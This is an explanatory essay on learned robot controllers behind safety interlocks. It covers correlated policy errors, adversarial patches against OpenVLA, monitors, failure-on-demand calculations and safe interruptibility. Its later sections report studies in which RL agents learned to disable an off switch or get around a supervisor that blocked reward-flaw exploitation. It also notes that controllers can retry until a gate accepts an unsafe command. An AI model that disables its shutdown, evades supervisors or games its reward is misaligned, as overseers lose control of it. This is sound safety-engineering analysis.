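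Policies built from the same original model can have even more errors in common. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied OpenVLA, a network that turns images and verbal instructions into robot movements, and an improved model based on it. They designed a single image patch using only a version of the original model, then placed it in the improved model's camera view. Across 400 simulated trials, the patch reduced the improved model's success rate from 98.25% to 5.75%. A patch designed on a version trained with recordings of real robots reduced the rate to 40.25%.

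A new training recipe raised the improved model's average success rate to 97.1%, from its predecessor's 76.5%, but the two models still shared a weakness. A factory that installs a better policy after an accident shouldn't assume that the update has removed the cause, even if the new policy does better on every ordinary test.

Lu and colleagues looked for the reason in the models' internal representations of images. A linear formula could predict about 65% of the variation in one model's representation from the other's. If two networks represent a scene this similarly, an image that causes an error in one is likely to cause an error in the other. Lu and colleagues also report that their method strengthened attacks on π0, a policy with a different underlying model and training data, which they describe as a much harder case.

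Someone who searches for an image that defeats several models, as in these attack studies, will find more shared errors than a factory would meet by accident. The improved OpenVLA model still succeeded between 41% and 69% of the time against earlier patches, which the attackers had designed less carefully for transfer. The studies show that different policies can share weaknesses, but they don't measure how often dust, glare or unfamiliar castings will trigger them in a factory.

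### How much diversity helps

Littlewood and Rushby think that people have drawn too negative a conclusion from the experiments, because diverse versions that share weaknesses, and so don't fail independently, can still be more reliable together than alone. They cite the flight control systems of Airbus aircraft, which use diverse software and, when they wrote, had apparently gone an enormous number of flying hours without a critical failure where that diversity applied.

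Ron and colleagues measured the benefit of majority voting by testing every possible group of three from their 48 programs. On average, an individual program failed on 387 of the million inputs, and a group of three failed on 131. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the individual programs.

This is a real improvement, but the averages overstate it a little. One very bad program accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, and was nearly always outvoted. Without that program, the single-program average would have been about 173, so the vote reduced failures by closer to a quarter than to two-thirds. Voting is very effective against unusual errors but can't correct an error that most of the voters make. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419, which is what one would expect if most of them contained two programs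 with the same circle mistake.

The table of robot policies is consistent with a similar benefit. On the can task, the diffusion policy's pattern made other diffusion policies fail every time, but the transformer still succeeded half the time. A factory with both policies might therefore keep working through some disturbances that would stop one of them.

Voting on movements is harder than voting on the output of a program. If one policy steers the arm to the left of a post and another steers it to the right, both may be correct, but averaging them would drive the arm into the post. It is safer to stop the arm when the policies' outputs differ. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. On the arm, this would catch an error that only one policy makes, but it would also cause some unnecessary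 stops when two good policies choose different routes.

It is harder to prove how much a particular combination of policies helps. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. A factory can reasonably use several policies to reduce accidents, but it shouldn't put the product of their error rates in a safety case.

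### Between the controller and its monitor

A monitor that makes the same mistakes as the controller will miss the demands that the controller causes. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a learned monitor that takes the same inputs as the learned component and predicts how risky its output is. Such a monitor may catch many errors, but if the arm's network mistakes a grey sleeve for a casting because the image is dark, the monitor has only the same dark image. If both networks learned from data with few grey sleeves, a brighter image may not help.

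Sensor processing can also undo diversity elsewhere in a system. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008. The cause was a poor algorithm, with no diverse backup, for removing spikes from readings of the wing's angle to the airflow.

The UK's Sizewell B nuclear plant has a more robust arrangement, in which either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, and regulators required its probability of failure on demand to be no worse than one in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that an engineer could plausibly claim it has no design faults.

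Littlewood and Rushby show why that claim is so useful. If the simple system has no design faults, it never fails because of one. If it does have a fault, a cautious assessor can assume that it fails every time the complex system does. The two then fail together no more often than the complex system's PFD multiplied by the probability that the simple system has a fault. With a 1% chance of a fault, that gives one in a hundred thousand. The usual objection about hard inputs doesn't apply, because whether the simple system has a fault doesn't depend on which demand arises. (The calculation leaves out hardware failures, and an assessor who is wrong about one of the two numbers may be wrong about the other.)

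This argument doesn't apply to a learned monitor. According to Bensalem and colleagues, failures in machine-learning models are so easy to find that no one can claim a model is possibly perfect. A plain relay may be simple enough to support that claim, and this is a stronger reason to prefer it than its low failure rate.

### How training can weaken a monitor

Even a monitor with its own sensors and no learned parts can become less effective when the controller changes. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) demonstrated this with a simulated car. A neural network drove the car, and a conventional program detected obstacles with a separate laser scanner and applied the brakes. The study tested versions of the network from five stages of training, each in 2,400 scenarios with varying traffic and numbers of pedestrians.

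They first let each network drive without the monitor and recorded every crash. They then replayed the same trips and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before each crash. This gave them the monitor's coverage, the fraction of crashes it prevented. Coverage is roughly one minus the PFD, except that it also counts as failures the cases where the monitor acts correctly but too late.

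In light traffic, coverage fell from 76% with C2 to 57% with C5, although the monitor hadn't changed. The results with twice as many vehicles were worse:

| Measure in heavier traffic | C2 | C5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage of the monitor | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The more trained network crashed 26% less often without the monitor but 18% more often with it. Terrosi and colleagues explain that the network had learned in training to avoid many of the hazards that the monitor handled well, so a larger share of the remaining hazards were ones that the monitor handled badly. An engineer who measured the monitor's coverage with C2 and assumed that it still held for C5 would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%, averaged over all the traffic conditions.

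The simulated car was very immature, and without the monitor C5 still crashed about once every two to three kilometres. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is. The trend was also inconsistent. C3 drove less safely than C2 and had lower coverage, and C5 with the monitor was still safer than C1 with it. These results come from one training run, so they can't show which pattern is typical.

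The robot arm's risk depends on what its interlock measures. If the engineer designed the overspeed trip for the fastest motion the drives can produce, it should handle one policy's overspeeds as well as another's. But a new policy might exceed the speed limit less often and press castings against people's hands more often. The relay would then prevent a smaller share of the injuries, and the arm could become more dangerous even though the relay still worked. An engineer who retests only the relay would miss this, so engineers should test the new policy and the relay together after retraining.

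### Which correlations an interlock is exposed to

Suppose the relay has its own sensors, logic and contactors, and nobody used the policy's training data or simulator to set it up. A policy error that recurs whenever the light is low makes the relay trip many times in one afternoon. If a thousand arms run the same weights, a thousand relays may have to trip on the same morning, and replacing half the policies with another model may not reduce that number much. Correlated errors don't prevent a relay from opening its contactors, except through the wear that repeated trips cause.

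Dependence between the controller and the interlock, by contrast, affects whether the interlock prevents harm when a demand arises. A slipping encoder that feeds both can hide an overspeed from the relay, and retraining can shift the demands towards hazards that the relay doesn't measure. The engineer has to fix the encoder only once, but has to check for a shift in demands every time the policy changes.

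## Calculating the bound

When the relay on the robot arm measures the right quantity, has its own sensors and acts fast enough, somebody can get hurt only if the relay has failed when a demand arises. An engineer can estimate how often this happens, and one part of the estimate, the probability that the relay has failed, doesn't depend on the learned controller.

### Accidents on one machine

A stuck contactor can stay hidden until the next test or demand. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance that the relay has failed by time t after a test is about λt. This is close to zero just after a test and reaches about λT just before the next one, where T is the interval between tests. The PFD is the average over that interval, as defined by Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, so

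PFD ≈ λT / 2

Take λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one dangerous failure in about 114 years, and a test once a year, so that T is 8,760 hours. The PFD is then 0.0044. If a demand arises every two years on average,

accident rate ≈ demand rate × PFD = 0.5 × 0.0044 = 0.0022 a year

or one accident in about 460 years. Both formulas appear in a master's thesis by Tveit (2015), *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, which notes that λT/2 is accurate only when λT is much smaller than 1.

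Testing more often is an easy way to lower the PFD, and monthly tests would bring it to about 0.0004. For rarely needed systems, HSE suggests a rule of thumb that the test interval be about a tenth of the average time between the interlock's failures or between demands, whichever is shorter. For this arm, that means a test roughly every ten weeks.

The PFD also depends on how many of the hidden failures the test finds. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (Brissaud and Oliveira, 2015) models systems in which the regular test finds 90% or 70% of them, and only a real demand reveals the rest. Suppose the yearly test on the arm finds 90%, and the other 10% build up over eight years, the period used in that model. The PFD rises to 0.0074, and almost half of that comes from failures the test can't find. A technician who tests the relay by pressing its stop button, without ever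 breaking a beam, could easily miss a similar share of failures.

### Why frequent demands don't multiply accidents forever

At 50 demands a year, the same product overestimates the accident rate, giving 0.22 a year, or one accident every four and a half years. The relay fails only once in about 114 years, and no accident can happen until it has failed. If the factory stops the arm after an accident and repairs the relay, each failure leads to at most one accident, so the accident rate can't exceed λ, about 0.0088 a year. Tveit likewise finds that the accident rate of a single-component system approaches its failure rate when demands are frequent.

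The product is wrong because it is calculated as if a relay that fails between tests stayed failed for half a year on average. With 50 demands a year, a demand usually acts as a test and reveals the failure within a week or so, though only by causing an accident.

A failure leads to an accident only if a demand arrives before the next test. If the relay is equally likely to fail at any point in the interval, and demands arrive at random at an average rate d, then

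accident rate ≈ λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−dT)) / (dT)]

When demands are rare, the part in square brackets is close to dT/2, which gives the familiar product again. When they are frequent, it is close to 1. For the relay in the example:

| Demands a year | Demand rate × PFD | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0022 | 0.0019 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.0070 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.0086 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 0.0087 |

Increasing demands from 5 a year to 500 raises the accident rate by only about a quarter, because the policy affects how soon a demand follows a relay failure, but not when the relay fails. Even a policy that constantly sent the worst possible command would cause at most one accident per relay failure.

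The ceiling is very useful for a learned controller, because the controller's demand rate is hard to establish. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, a 2016 paper, calculates that keeping demands to one a year requires a machine and its control system to fail dangerously no more than about once in 10,000 hours, and puts this at the very limit of what can practically be tested. To show it with 95% confidence, a factory would need about 30,000 hours of running without a demand, and it would have to start again after retraining the policy. A thousand arms could collect those hours in little more than a day, but they might all be running in the same weather and handling the same castings. An engineer who relies on the ceiling needs to know only λ, which is a property of the relay and doesn't change when the policy does.

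Using the product at high demand rates can also waste money. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, a 2025 paper, cites the risk of over-engineering as a reason to use a failure rate instead of a PFD for systems that act more than once a year. Suppose the factory will tolerate one accident a century. With 50 demands a year, the product requires a PFD of 0.0002, about 22 times lower than the relay's. By the fuller formula, the relay already meets the target, with one accident in about 116 years.

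### What the ceiling depends on

The bound holds only if the relay's failures are unrelated to what the controller is doing. If a designer forgot that the arm can throw a casting, the relay misses every thrown casting. The accident rate then equals the rate at which the policy throws castings towards people, and no bound applies until someone corrects the design.

The factory also has to repair the relay before the arm runs again. If a replacement takes a month and the arm keeps working in the meantime, then at 50 demands a year about four more accidents will follow the first. Someone also has to notice the failure and report it. If a worker jumps clear of the arm and tells nobody, the failed relay stays in service.

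Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, simulated this for protection with two redundant channels. The accident rate levelled off as demands became more frequent if the operators took the system out of service once both channels were known to have failed, but it kept rising in proportion to the demands if the system stayed in use during repairs.

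Both versions also had a range in which more demands led to fewer accidents, because the demands revealed a failure in one channel before the other failed. Eisinger and colleagues warn that this benefit depends on recording each demand and checking the components afterwards. On the arm, the relay meets this condition by checking both contactors before a reset.

Finally, the trips themselves must not cause failures. *Probabilistic Model-Based Safety Analysis*, a 2010 paper, explains that engineers often give a mechanical device a failure probability per activation, because it can fail at the moment it has to move. If the relay has a probability w of failing each time it acts, the ceiling becomes

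accident rate ≤ λ + d × w

and it rises with the demand rate d. Suppose w is one in 100,000. At 50 demands a year, this adds only 0.0005 accidents a year. At 50 demands a day, it adds about 0.18, which is some twenty times the original ceiling.

A trip counter can restore a bound that holds for any policy. If the relay permanently locks the arm out after 100 trips in a year, d can't exceed about 100, and the bound is 0.0088 + 0.0010 = 0.0098 accidents a year. The engineer still has to know w, which may rise as the contactors wear, so it would be wise to replace them after a fixed number of trips.

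### Two channels with a shared blind spot

For good industrial equipment, λ can be tiny. The Siemens emergency-stop chain described earlier would have a ceiling of one accident in about 15,500 years. At that rate, the relay's own design faults are probably a bigger worry than its contactors.

A common response is to add a second protective channel, so that the arm stops if either channel detects the danger. If channel A misses a fraction p_A of demands and channel B misses a fraction p_B, it is tempting to multiply the two. A result by Littlewood and Miller, restated by Littlewood and Rushby, gives the missing term:

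P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A is how difficult a demand is for channel A, meaning the probability that a channel developed the same way as A would fail on it, and θ_B is the same for B. The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for one channel also tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose the factory installs two learned person detectors, one using cameras and the other a laser scanner, and each misses 1% of people. Neither detector's training recordings included anyone crawling, and both detectors always miss a crawling person. Crawling accounts for 0.5% of demands. On all other demands, each detector misses about 0.5% of people, independently of the other. The product p_A × p_B is one in ten thousand, but both detectors miss about one person in two hundred, fifty times as many. The covariance makes up 98% of this joint miss rate.

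More training on standing people would hardly help. If it halved the ordinary misses, each detector's overall score would improve noticeably, but about one person in two hundred would still go undetected by both. Training on a few recordings of people crawling might remove most of the risk.

The covariance can also be negative. If the cameras fail only in the dark and the laser scanner fails only in dust, and the cell is never both dark and dusty, the two never fail together. But an engineer usually doesn't know the covariance and can't easily estimate it. To show directly that the pair misses no more than one demand in 100,000, the factory would need about 300,000 realistic test demands without a joint miss.

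### The bound for a possibly perfect channel

Littlewood and Rushby's argument about Sizewell B, described earlier, avoids the covariance by using the probability that channel B contains a design fault instead of how often it fails. The idea grew out of one researcher's work in the early 1990s on the difficult job of assessing the combined reliability of the plant's two protection systems. Much of the software-based system's complexity came from useful extras, such as testing its own hardware, that a simple shutdown system can do without.

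Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "possibly perfect" if it may have no faults that could ever cause a critical failure. This is a narrower claim than correctness. A relay that lights the wrong indicator lamp could still be perfect in this sense, as long as it always stops the arm. But a relay proved to match its specification is imperfect if the specification contains the wrong speed limit.

Let p_A be the probability that channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and let q_B be the probability that channel B is imperfect. Written out in full, the argument takes three steps:

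1. If B is perfect, the two channels can't both fail, so P(both fail) = P(both fail and B is imperfect).
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails on every demand on which A fails. Then P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
3. Whether B is imperfect was settled when somebody designed it, and tells us nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities therefore multiply, and P(both fail) ≤ p_A × q_B.

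Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues explain the third step with two urns in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (2017). One urn contains a ball for each demand that could arise, coloured black if A gets that demand wrong. The other contains a ball for each design that B's developers might have produced, coloured black if the design is imperfect. Drawing a black ball from one urn doesn't change the chance of drawing a black ball from the other.

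The same reasoning doesn't work for two ordinary failure probabilities, because whether each channel fails then depends on the same randomly selected demand. If that demand is a person crawling, both detectors fail.

The bound leaves out random hardware failures. Littlewood and Rushby say that these are better understood than design faults and small by comparison, and that including them would be easy. The omission may matter more for a plain relay. With a yearly test, the relay in the example has a hardware PFD of 0.0044, which could well exceed the probability of a serious mistake in such a simple design.

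### The controller as the unreliable channel

The robot arm has a slightly different structure, because its learned policy runs the machine and only the relay protects it. Littlewood and Rushby cover this case too, and their formula for it is

accident rate ≤ M + F × q_B

where F is the rate at which the controller makes dangerous errors, q_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of accidents from parts that both share, such as a common sensor. If the policy makes 50 dangerous errors a year, the relay has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being imperfect, and they share nothing, the bound is 0.05 accidents a year.

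This bound depends on the controller, since doubling F doubles the bound. It is also an average of two possibilities. There is a 99.9% chance that the relay has no design faults and a 0.1% chance that it has a fault, which the calculation assumes lets all 50 errors through every year.

A related result is better suited to a learned controller. Zhao and colleagues point out that a system's probability of perfection is a lower bound on the probability that it runs without failure for any length of time. If the relay has a 99.9% chance of being perfect, the chance that one of its design faults ever causes an accident is at most 0.1%, however many dangerous errors the policy makes. But "perfect" has to cover every demand the arm could physically produce. If the engineers checked the relay only against the current policy's motions, a retrained policy could produce demands that nobody considered.

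It is hard to show by testing that a channel is perfect. A long run without failures could mean that the relay is perfect or that it fails only once in ten million demands. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues found that, under the most cautious assumptions, even an infinite number of successful tests need not increase confidence in perfection. They therefore propose the weaker idea of a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose PFD is below some tiny value ε. With q_B now the probability that B isn't even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

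P(both fail) ≤ p_A × q_B + ε × (1 − q_B)

One proposal is to choose ε so that a failure is unlikely over the whole life of the system or fleet. For a reactor with two demands a year over 50 years, ε = 10⁻⁴ gives about a 99% chance of no failures. A thousand robot arms with 50 demands a year each would face 500,000 demands in ten years, so the same chance would require an ε of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The required ε therefore depends on the controller, because a policy that causes more demands needs a relay with a lower probability of failure per demand.

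### An assessor's doubts

Nobody knows p_A or q_B exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the designers understood the hazards well or badly. If the designers understood the hazards well, p_A is 0.0001 and q_B is 0.001. If not, p_A is 0.0019 and q_B is 0.019. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, and multiplying them gives one in 100,000. But averaging the products for the two cases gives 1.8 in 100,000, almost twice as much, because the high values occur together.

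Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C for any problem that would defeat both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement:

P(both fail) ≤ C + p_A × q_B

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, partly because UK nuclear guidance advises assessors not to claim less than this for common-cause faults. With p_A at 10⁻³ and q_B at 10⁻², the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵. If engineers improve both to 10⁻⁴, their product falls to 10⁻⁸, but the total only falls to about 10⁻⁵. C then accounts for nearly all of the risk, so improving either channel further would barely reduce the total.

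An incident on an Airbus A340 in February 2005 shows what C has to cover. Two engines stopped during a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one the system had judged healthier could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its low-fuel warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers may have added this condition to avoid false alarms. The condition made the warning depend on the same flawed judgement of which computer was healthy, so a second fuel gauge of the same kind would not have helped.

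Littlewood and Povyakalo offer another way to handle linked beliefs, which Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that q_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the system's PFD is below 10⁻⁸, however the two beliefs are linked. But this leaves up to a 15% chance that the PFD is higher by an unknown amount, so the result can't replace an average in an accident forecast. For the relay, C looks more practical because it requires the engineers to write down a number for what they may have misunderstood.

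### Controllers that try again

The protective devices discussed so far measure what the machine does. Some designs instead put a gate between the controller and the machine to check each command before the machine carries it out. If the gate rejects a command, a learned controller may propose another. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a preprint still marked as a draft, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ask when such a gate can guarantee safety for every possible controller.

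They begin with a gate that tests each command separately and wrongly accepts an unsafe one 5% of the time. Suppose every command the controller can think of is unsafe, and the errors of the tests are independent. The chance that the gate accepts at least one of k commands is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

which is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. The controller doesn't need to be trying to defeat the gate. It only has to keep proposing different commands until one gets through, which is how many planning systems normally work. Automatic resets weaken a relay with independent misses in the same way.

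The harm depends on how the gate's errors are related across tries. If the gate makes the same mistake about every command, retrying adds nothing, and the chance that an unsafe command gets through stays at 5%. If its mistakes never overlap, an unsafe command is certain to get through within 20 tries. An engineer who has measured only the 5% rate can't tell which case applies.

The remedy is to judge the whole set of allowed commands at once. Before the controller proposes a command, the gate determines which commands it will accept in the current situation, and the engineer limits the probability that this set contains any unsafe command. Wan and colleagues call this property setwise soundness, and prove that it is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that covers every controller. However often a controller tries, it can get an unsafe command accepted only if the set contains one, and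 the worst controller will choose an unsafe command whenever the set does. The worst controller's probability of executing an unsafe command therefore equals the probability that the set contains one.

A command is "unsafe" here if the designers' analysis doesn't certify it, even though it may turn out to be harmless. The condition is therefore necessary for blocking uncertified commands, but not for avoiding accidents. To guarantee safety itself, Wan and colleagues also need a verified fallback for when the gate rejects a command, and a design analysis that holds for every controller.

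Small probabilities can add up over time. If a gate makes ten decisions a second and each set has a one-in-a-million chance of containing an unsafe command, the bound reaches 3.6% after an hour. Wan and colleagues recommend computing the set from an estimate of the machine's state with a fixed rule and no random sampling. The only remaining statistical risk is that the true state falls outside the estimated range at some point during the run. The range has to cover all the measured quantities together. If a robot has 13 of them, each with an independent 95% chance of lying within its range, the chance that all 13 do is about 51%.

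An overspeed relay already works rather like a gate with a fixed set of permitted actions. It allows any speed below its limit, and the limit stays the same when the policy produces new behavior. Unlike a gate, the relay acts after the arm has moved too fast, so the engineer has to allow for the stopping distance.

### No way around the gate

The guarantee assumes the controller can reach the machine only through the gate. If a software bug lets the controller command the drives directly 1% of the time, and half of those commands are unsafe, then at least 0.5% of the executed commands are unsafe, however good the gate is. A gate that skips its check when the controller reports high confidence has the same weakness, because the controller could report high confidence every time.

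The relay does well on this condition because its contactors sit in the only power supply to the arm's motors. But a gripper often runs on compressed air from a separate supply. In that case the contactors don't prevent the policy from opening the gripper mid-swing and throwing a casting, so the factory needs another barrier for that hazard. Wan and colleagues limit their theorem to a single gate and say the bookkeeping would have to be redone for several gates on separate channels.

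### What the sensors can't distinguish

A gate also can't respond to a difference that its sensors don't detect. Suppose a command is safe in one situation and unsafe in another. Let a be the maximum chance that the gate allows something unsafe in the dangerous situation, and b the maximum chance that it refuses the safe command in the harmless one. Wan and colleagues prove that

a + b + δ ≥ 1

where δ measures how well the gate's observations distinguish the two situations. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if the gate can always tell them apart.

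For example, once a worker has walked through a light curtain and is standing beside the lathe, the curtain gives the same reading as when the cell is empty, so δ is 0. If a gate with only this sensor lets the arm start 99% of the time when the cell is empty, it will also do so 99% of the time when the worker is inside, however good its software is. With a floor sensor that raises δ to 0.9, a and b could both be as low as 5%, though a real gate may not achieve this.

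The factory doesn't always need to know whether the cell is empty. It can fence the cell so that nobody can be inside, or allow only motions slow enough to be safe even with a worker there. With the latch, the information comes from a colleague who looks into the cell before pressing the reset button. If the gate has no information about whether the cell is empty, the factory can't combine fast motion in an apparently empty cell, a high chance of starting, and a low risk to anyone inside.

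The preprint reports no experiments, and its theorems depend on the designers knowing which commands are safe in each state of the machine. Determining this is fairly easy for a speed limit, but it may be most of the work for a robot that handles unfamiliar objects around people. The result is still valuable because it identifies what a factory must leave unchanged to replace the policy without redoing the safety argument.

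### A thousand machines on the same morning

A new kind of casting could make every arm in the earlier fleet of 1,000 accelerate towards somebody on the same morning, placing one demand on each relay. If the relays fail independently with a PFD of 0.0044, about four will fail and about four people will be hurt. There is about a 1% chance that nobody is hurt and about a 1.5% chance of ten or more accidents.

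Now suppose that the relays never fail at random, but there is a 0.0044 chance that their common design has a fault which this demand triggers. The average is still 4.4 accidents (0.0044 × 1,000), but there is now a 99.56% chance that nobody is hurt and a 0.44% chance that all 1,000 relays fail.

The timing of the demands doesn't change the average either, as long as nobody intervenes. If the new castings reached one factory at a time, 1,000 arms would still face 1,000 demands. But the company could then stop the whole fleet after the first miss, and this makes an enormous difference:

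| How the relays fail | Average accidents if all demands come at once | Average accidents if demands come one at a time and the fleet stops after the first miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4.4 | 0.99 |
| Through a shared design fault | 4.4 | 0.0044 |

When demands come one at a time, stopping the fleet prevents about three-quarters of the accidents from independent failures and 99.9% of those from a shared fault. The first demand reveals a shared fault before any other relay has to act. If the policy's errors make all the demands coincide, the company can't stop the fleet in time, because all the misses happen at once.

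Real cases will often lie in between. Suppose the 1,000 demands are spread evenly over an eight-hour day, and it takes an hour to report the first accident and stop the fleet. Another 125 arms face a demand in that hour. Independent failures would add about half an accident on average, while a shared fault would add 125. Cruise kept the rest of its fleet running after the San Francisco collision, so an hour may be optimistic.

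The type of failure matters even more if the same demand occurs the next morning. If failures are independent, the first morning will have revealed the failed relays, provided that each trip exercised the whole device. After repairs, only relays that failed in the 24 hours since can miss, and we expect 1,000 × 10⁻⁶ × 24, or 0.024, of them. Apart from the effect of wear, the network can send its worst command every morning without bringing the number of accidents back to four. If the relays share a design fault, all 1,000 miss again until somebody corrects the design.

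The expected number of misses also depends on when technicians test the relays. If they test every relay in the same week each year, the number ranges from almost none just after the tests to nearly nine just before the next ones. Spreading the tests over the year keeps it close to four, so a bad software update can't arrive when every relay is nearly a year past its last test.

A real fleet will face both independent failures and shared design faults. Adding a one-in-a-thousand chance of a shared fault raises the average from 4.4 accidents to 5.4, and raises the chance of about a thousand accidents in one morning from practically zero to one in a thousand. If half the arms used a relay of a different design, with the same chance of a fault, the average would stay at 5.4 and the chance of some shared fault would nearly double, but a single fault would affect 500 arms instead of all of them.

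As with the staged restarts, the company can separate the demands in time by installing a new policy on one arm first, or by sending a new supplier's castings to one factory a week before the rest. This works only for changes the company controls.

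## Training and running a learned controller behind an interlock

A factory that trains the arm's policy by trial and error will want the relay on, because an untrained policy makes many dangerous movements. The relay then affects what the policy learns, because the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more reward (a score for doing the task well), and every trip changes that score or cuts an attempt short.

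### What trips teach a policy

Suppose the light curtain stops the arm whenever somebody walks in during training. The algorithm gets no data on moving near a person, so the policy doesn't learn to slow down for one. This makes no difference while the curtain works, but if it fails, the arm carries on at full speed. The accident calculations in the last section still hold, since they already count every missed demand as an accident, but the factory doesn't have the second layer of protection it may have thought it had.

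A policy can learn to trip the interlock. If the score falls by one point for every second that a casting is out of place, and a trip ends the attempt without a penalty, tripping at once scores better than spending thirty seconds on an awkward casting. The engineer can prevent this by deducting more points for a trip than the policy could lose in the longest attempt.

With such a penalty, the best score often lies just below the threshold. Suppose the arm earns up to one point per cycle, in proportion to its speed, and the relay trips at 1.5 m/s. The peak speed varies around the speed v that the policy aims for, with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, and each trip costs c points. The best v maximises

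v / 1.5 − c × P(peak speed > 1.5)

At 120 cycles an hour, this gives:

| Cost of a trip, c | Best speed to aim for | Average time between trips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 m/s | 8 hours |
| 100 | 1.31 m/s | 100 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.28 m/s | 1,100 hours |

Penalizing trips a hundred times as heavily lowers the speed by only about 5%. Running near the limit isn't dangerous in itself if the engineer chose the limit well. But the margin suits only the variation that the policy met in training. If heavier castings double the standard deviation, every arm running the policy in the middle row trips about every 17 minutes instead of every 100 hours.

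Interruptions can also bias the data. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in. If each outing counts as one task, going outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, although its designers wanted the opposite.

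Orseau and Armstrong note that deleting the interrupted attempts is likely to introduce its own bias. On the arm, the fast attempts left in the data would be the ones that happened to stay below the limit, which would make high speed look safer than it is.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong's solution, published in 2016, starts by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. In a simplified form, the robot chooses action a in situation s with probability

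θ × I(s) × π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ × I(s)) × π(a|s)

Here π is the policy the robot is learning, and π_INT is what it does when interrupted, such as standing still. I(s) indicates whether situation s calls for an interruption, and θ is the chance that the interruption then takes effect. θ starts below 1 so the robot can still explore, and rises towards 1 over time.

The policy π is safely interruptible if, for any choice of I and π_INT, there is some such schedule for θ under which π's decisions eventually become as good as those of the best uninterrupted policy. The robot ends up acting as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

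Whether an algorithm meets this definition can depend on one term in its update. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate Q(s, a), the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next situation)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action the robot actually takes next)

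r is the immediate reward and γ discounts later rewards. When rain leads to a shutdown, Sarsa uses the low value of the forced shutdown, which makes going outside look worse. Q-learning uses the best action that the robot could have taken, so the shutdown doesn't count against going outside. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. A small change fixes Sarsa: the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

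The proofs assume that there are finitely many situations, that each can be reached from every other, and that the robot keeps trying every action in all of them. A relay that trips every time violates the last assumption, because the algorithm never finds out what the policy's own actions would have done beyond the limit. No factory should let the relay ignore some overspeeds to help the policy learn, but the policy could explore them in a simulator. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, which are common in robotics, can easily be made safely interruptible.

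Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to other kinds of override. They found that an algorithm's response depends on the objective it optimises. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa ignore overrides, while methods that simply search for the highest total reward fully account for them. In a small simulated world with an off switch, ordinary Sarsa and a search method learned to disable the switch, but Q-learning and the modified Sarsa did not.

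Ignoring overrides has a drawback. In another simulated world, the robot could drink whisky that made its later moves erratic. The two algorithms that had left the off switch alone drank it, and the other two avoided it. In a third test, a supervisor blocked the robot whenever its policy exploited a flaw in the reward. Q-learning kept trying to exploit the flaw and the supervisor kept stopping it, while the search method found a way around the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's behaviour arguably preferable because it makes the flaw obvious.

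For the robot arm, a policy that ignores trips will keep triggering the relay as often as before, which adds wear but leaves a clear record. A policy that adapts to trips will cause fewer of them, and the factory has to find out why. The arm may be braking earlier, or it may be moving more in a part of the cell that the sensors cover poorly. Separate hardware stops the policy from switching the relay off, but doesn't stop it from exploiting poor sensor coverage. Penalising the hazard itself, measured as directly as possible, therefore seems better than penalising only the trip.

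### The PSI cyclotron

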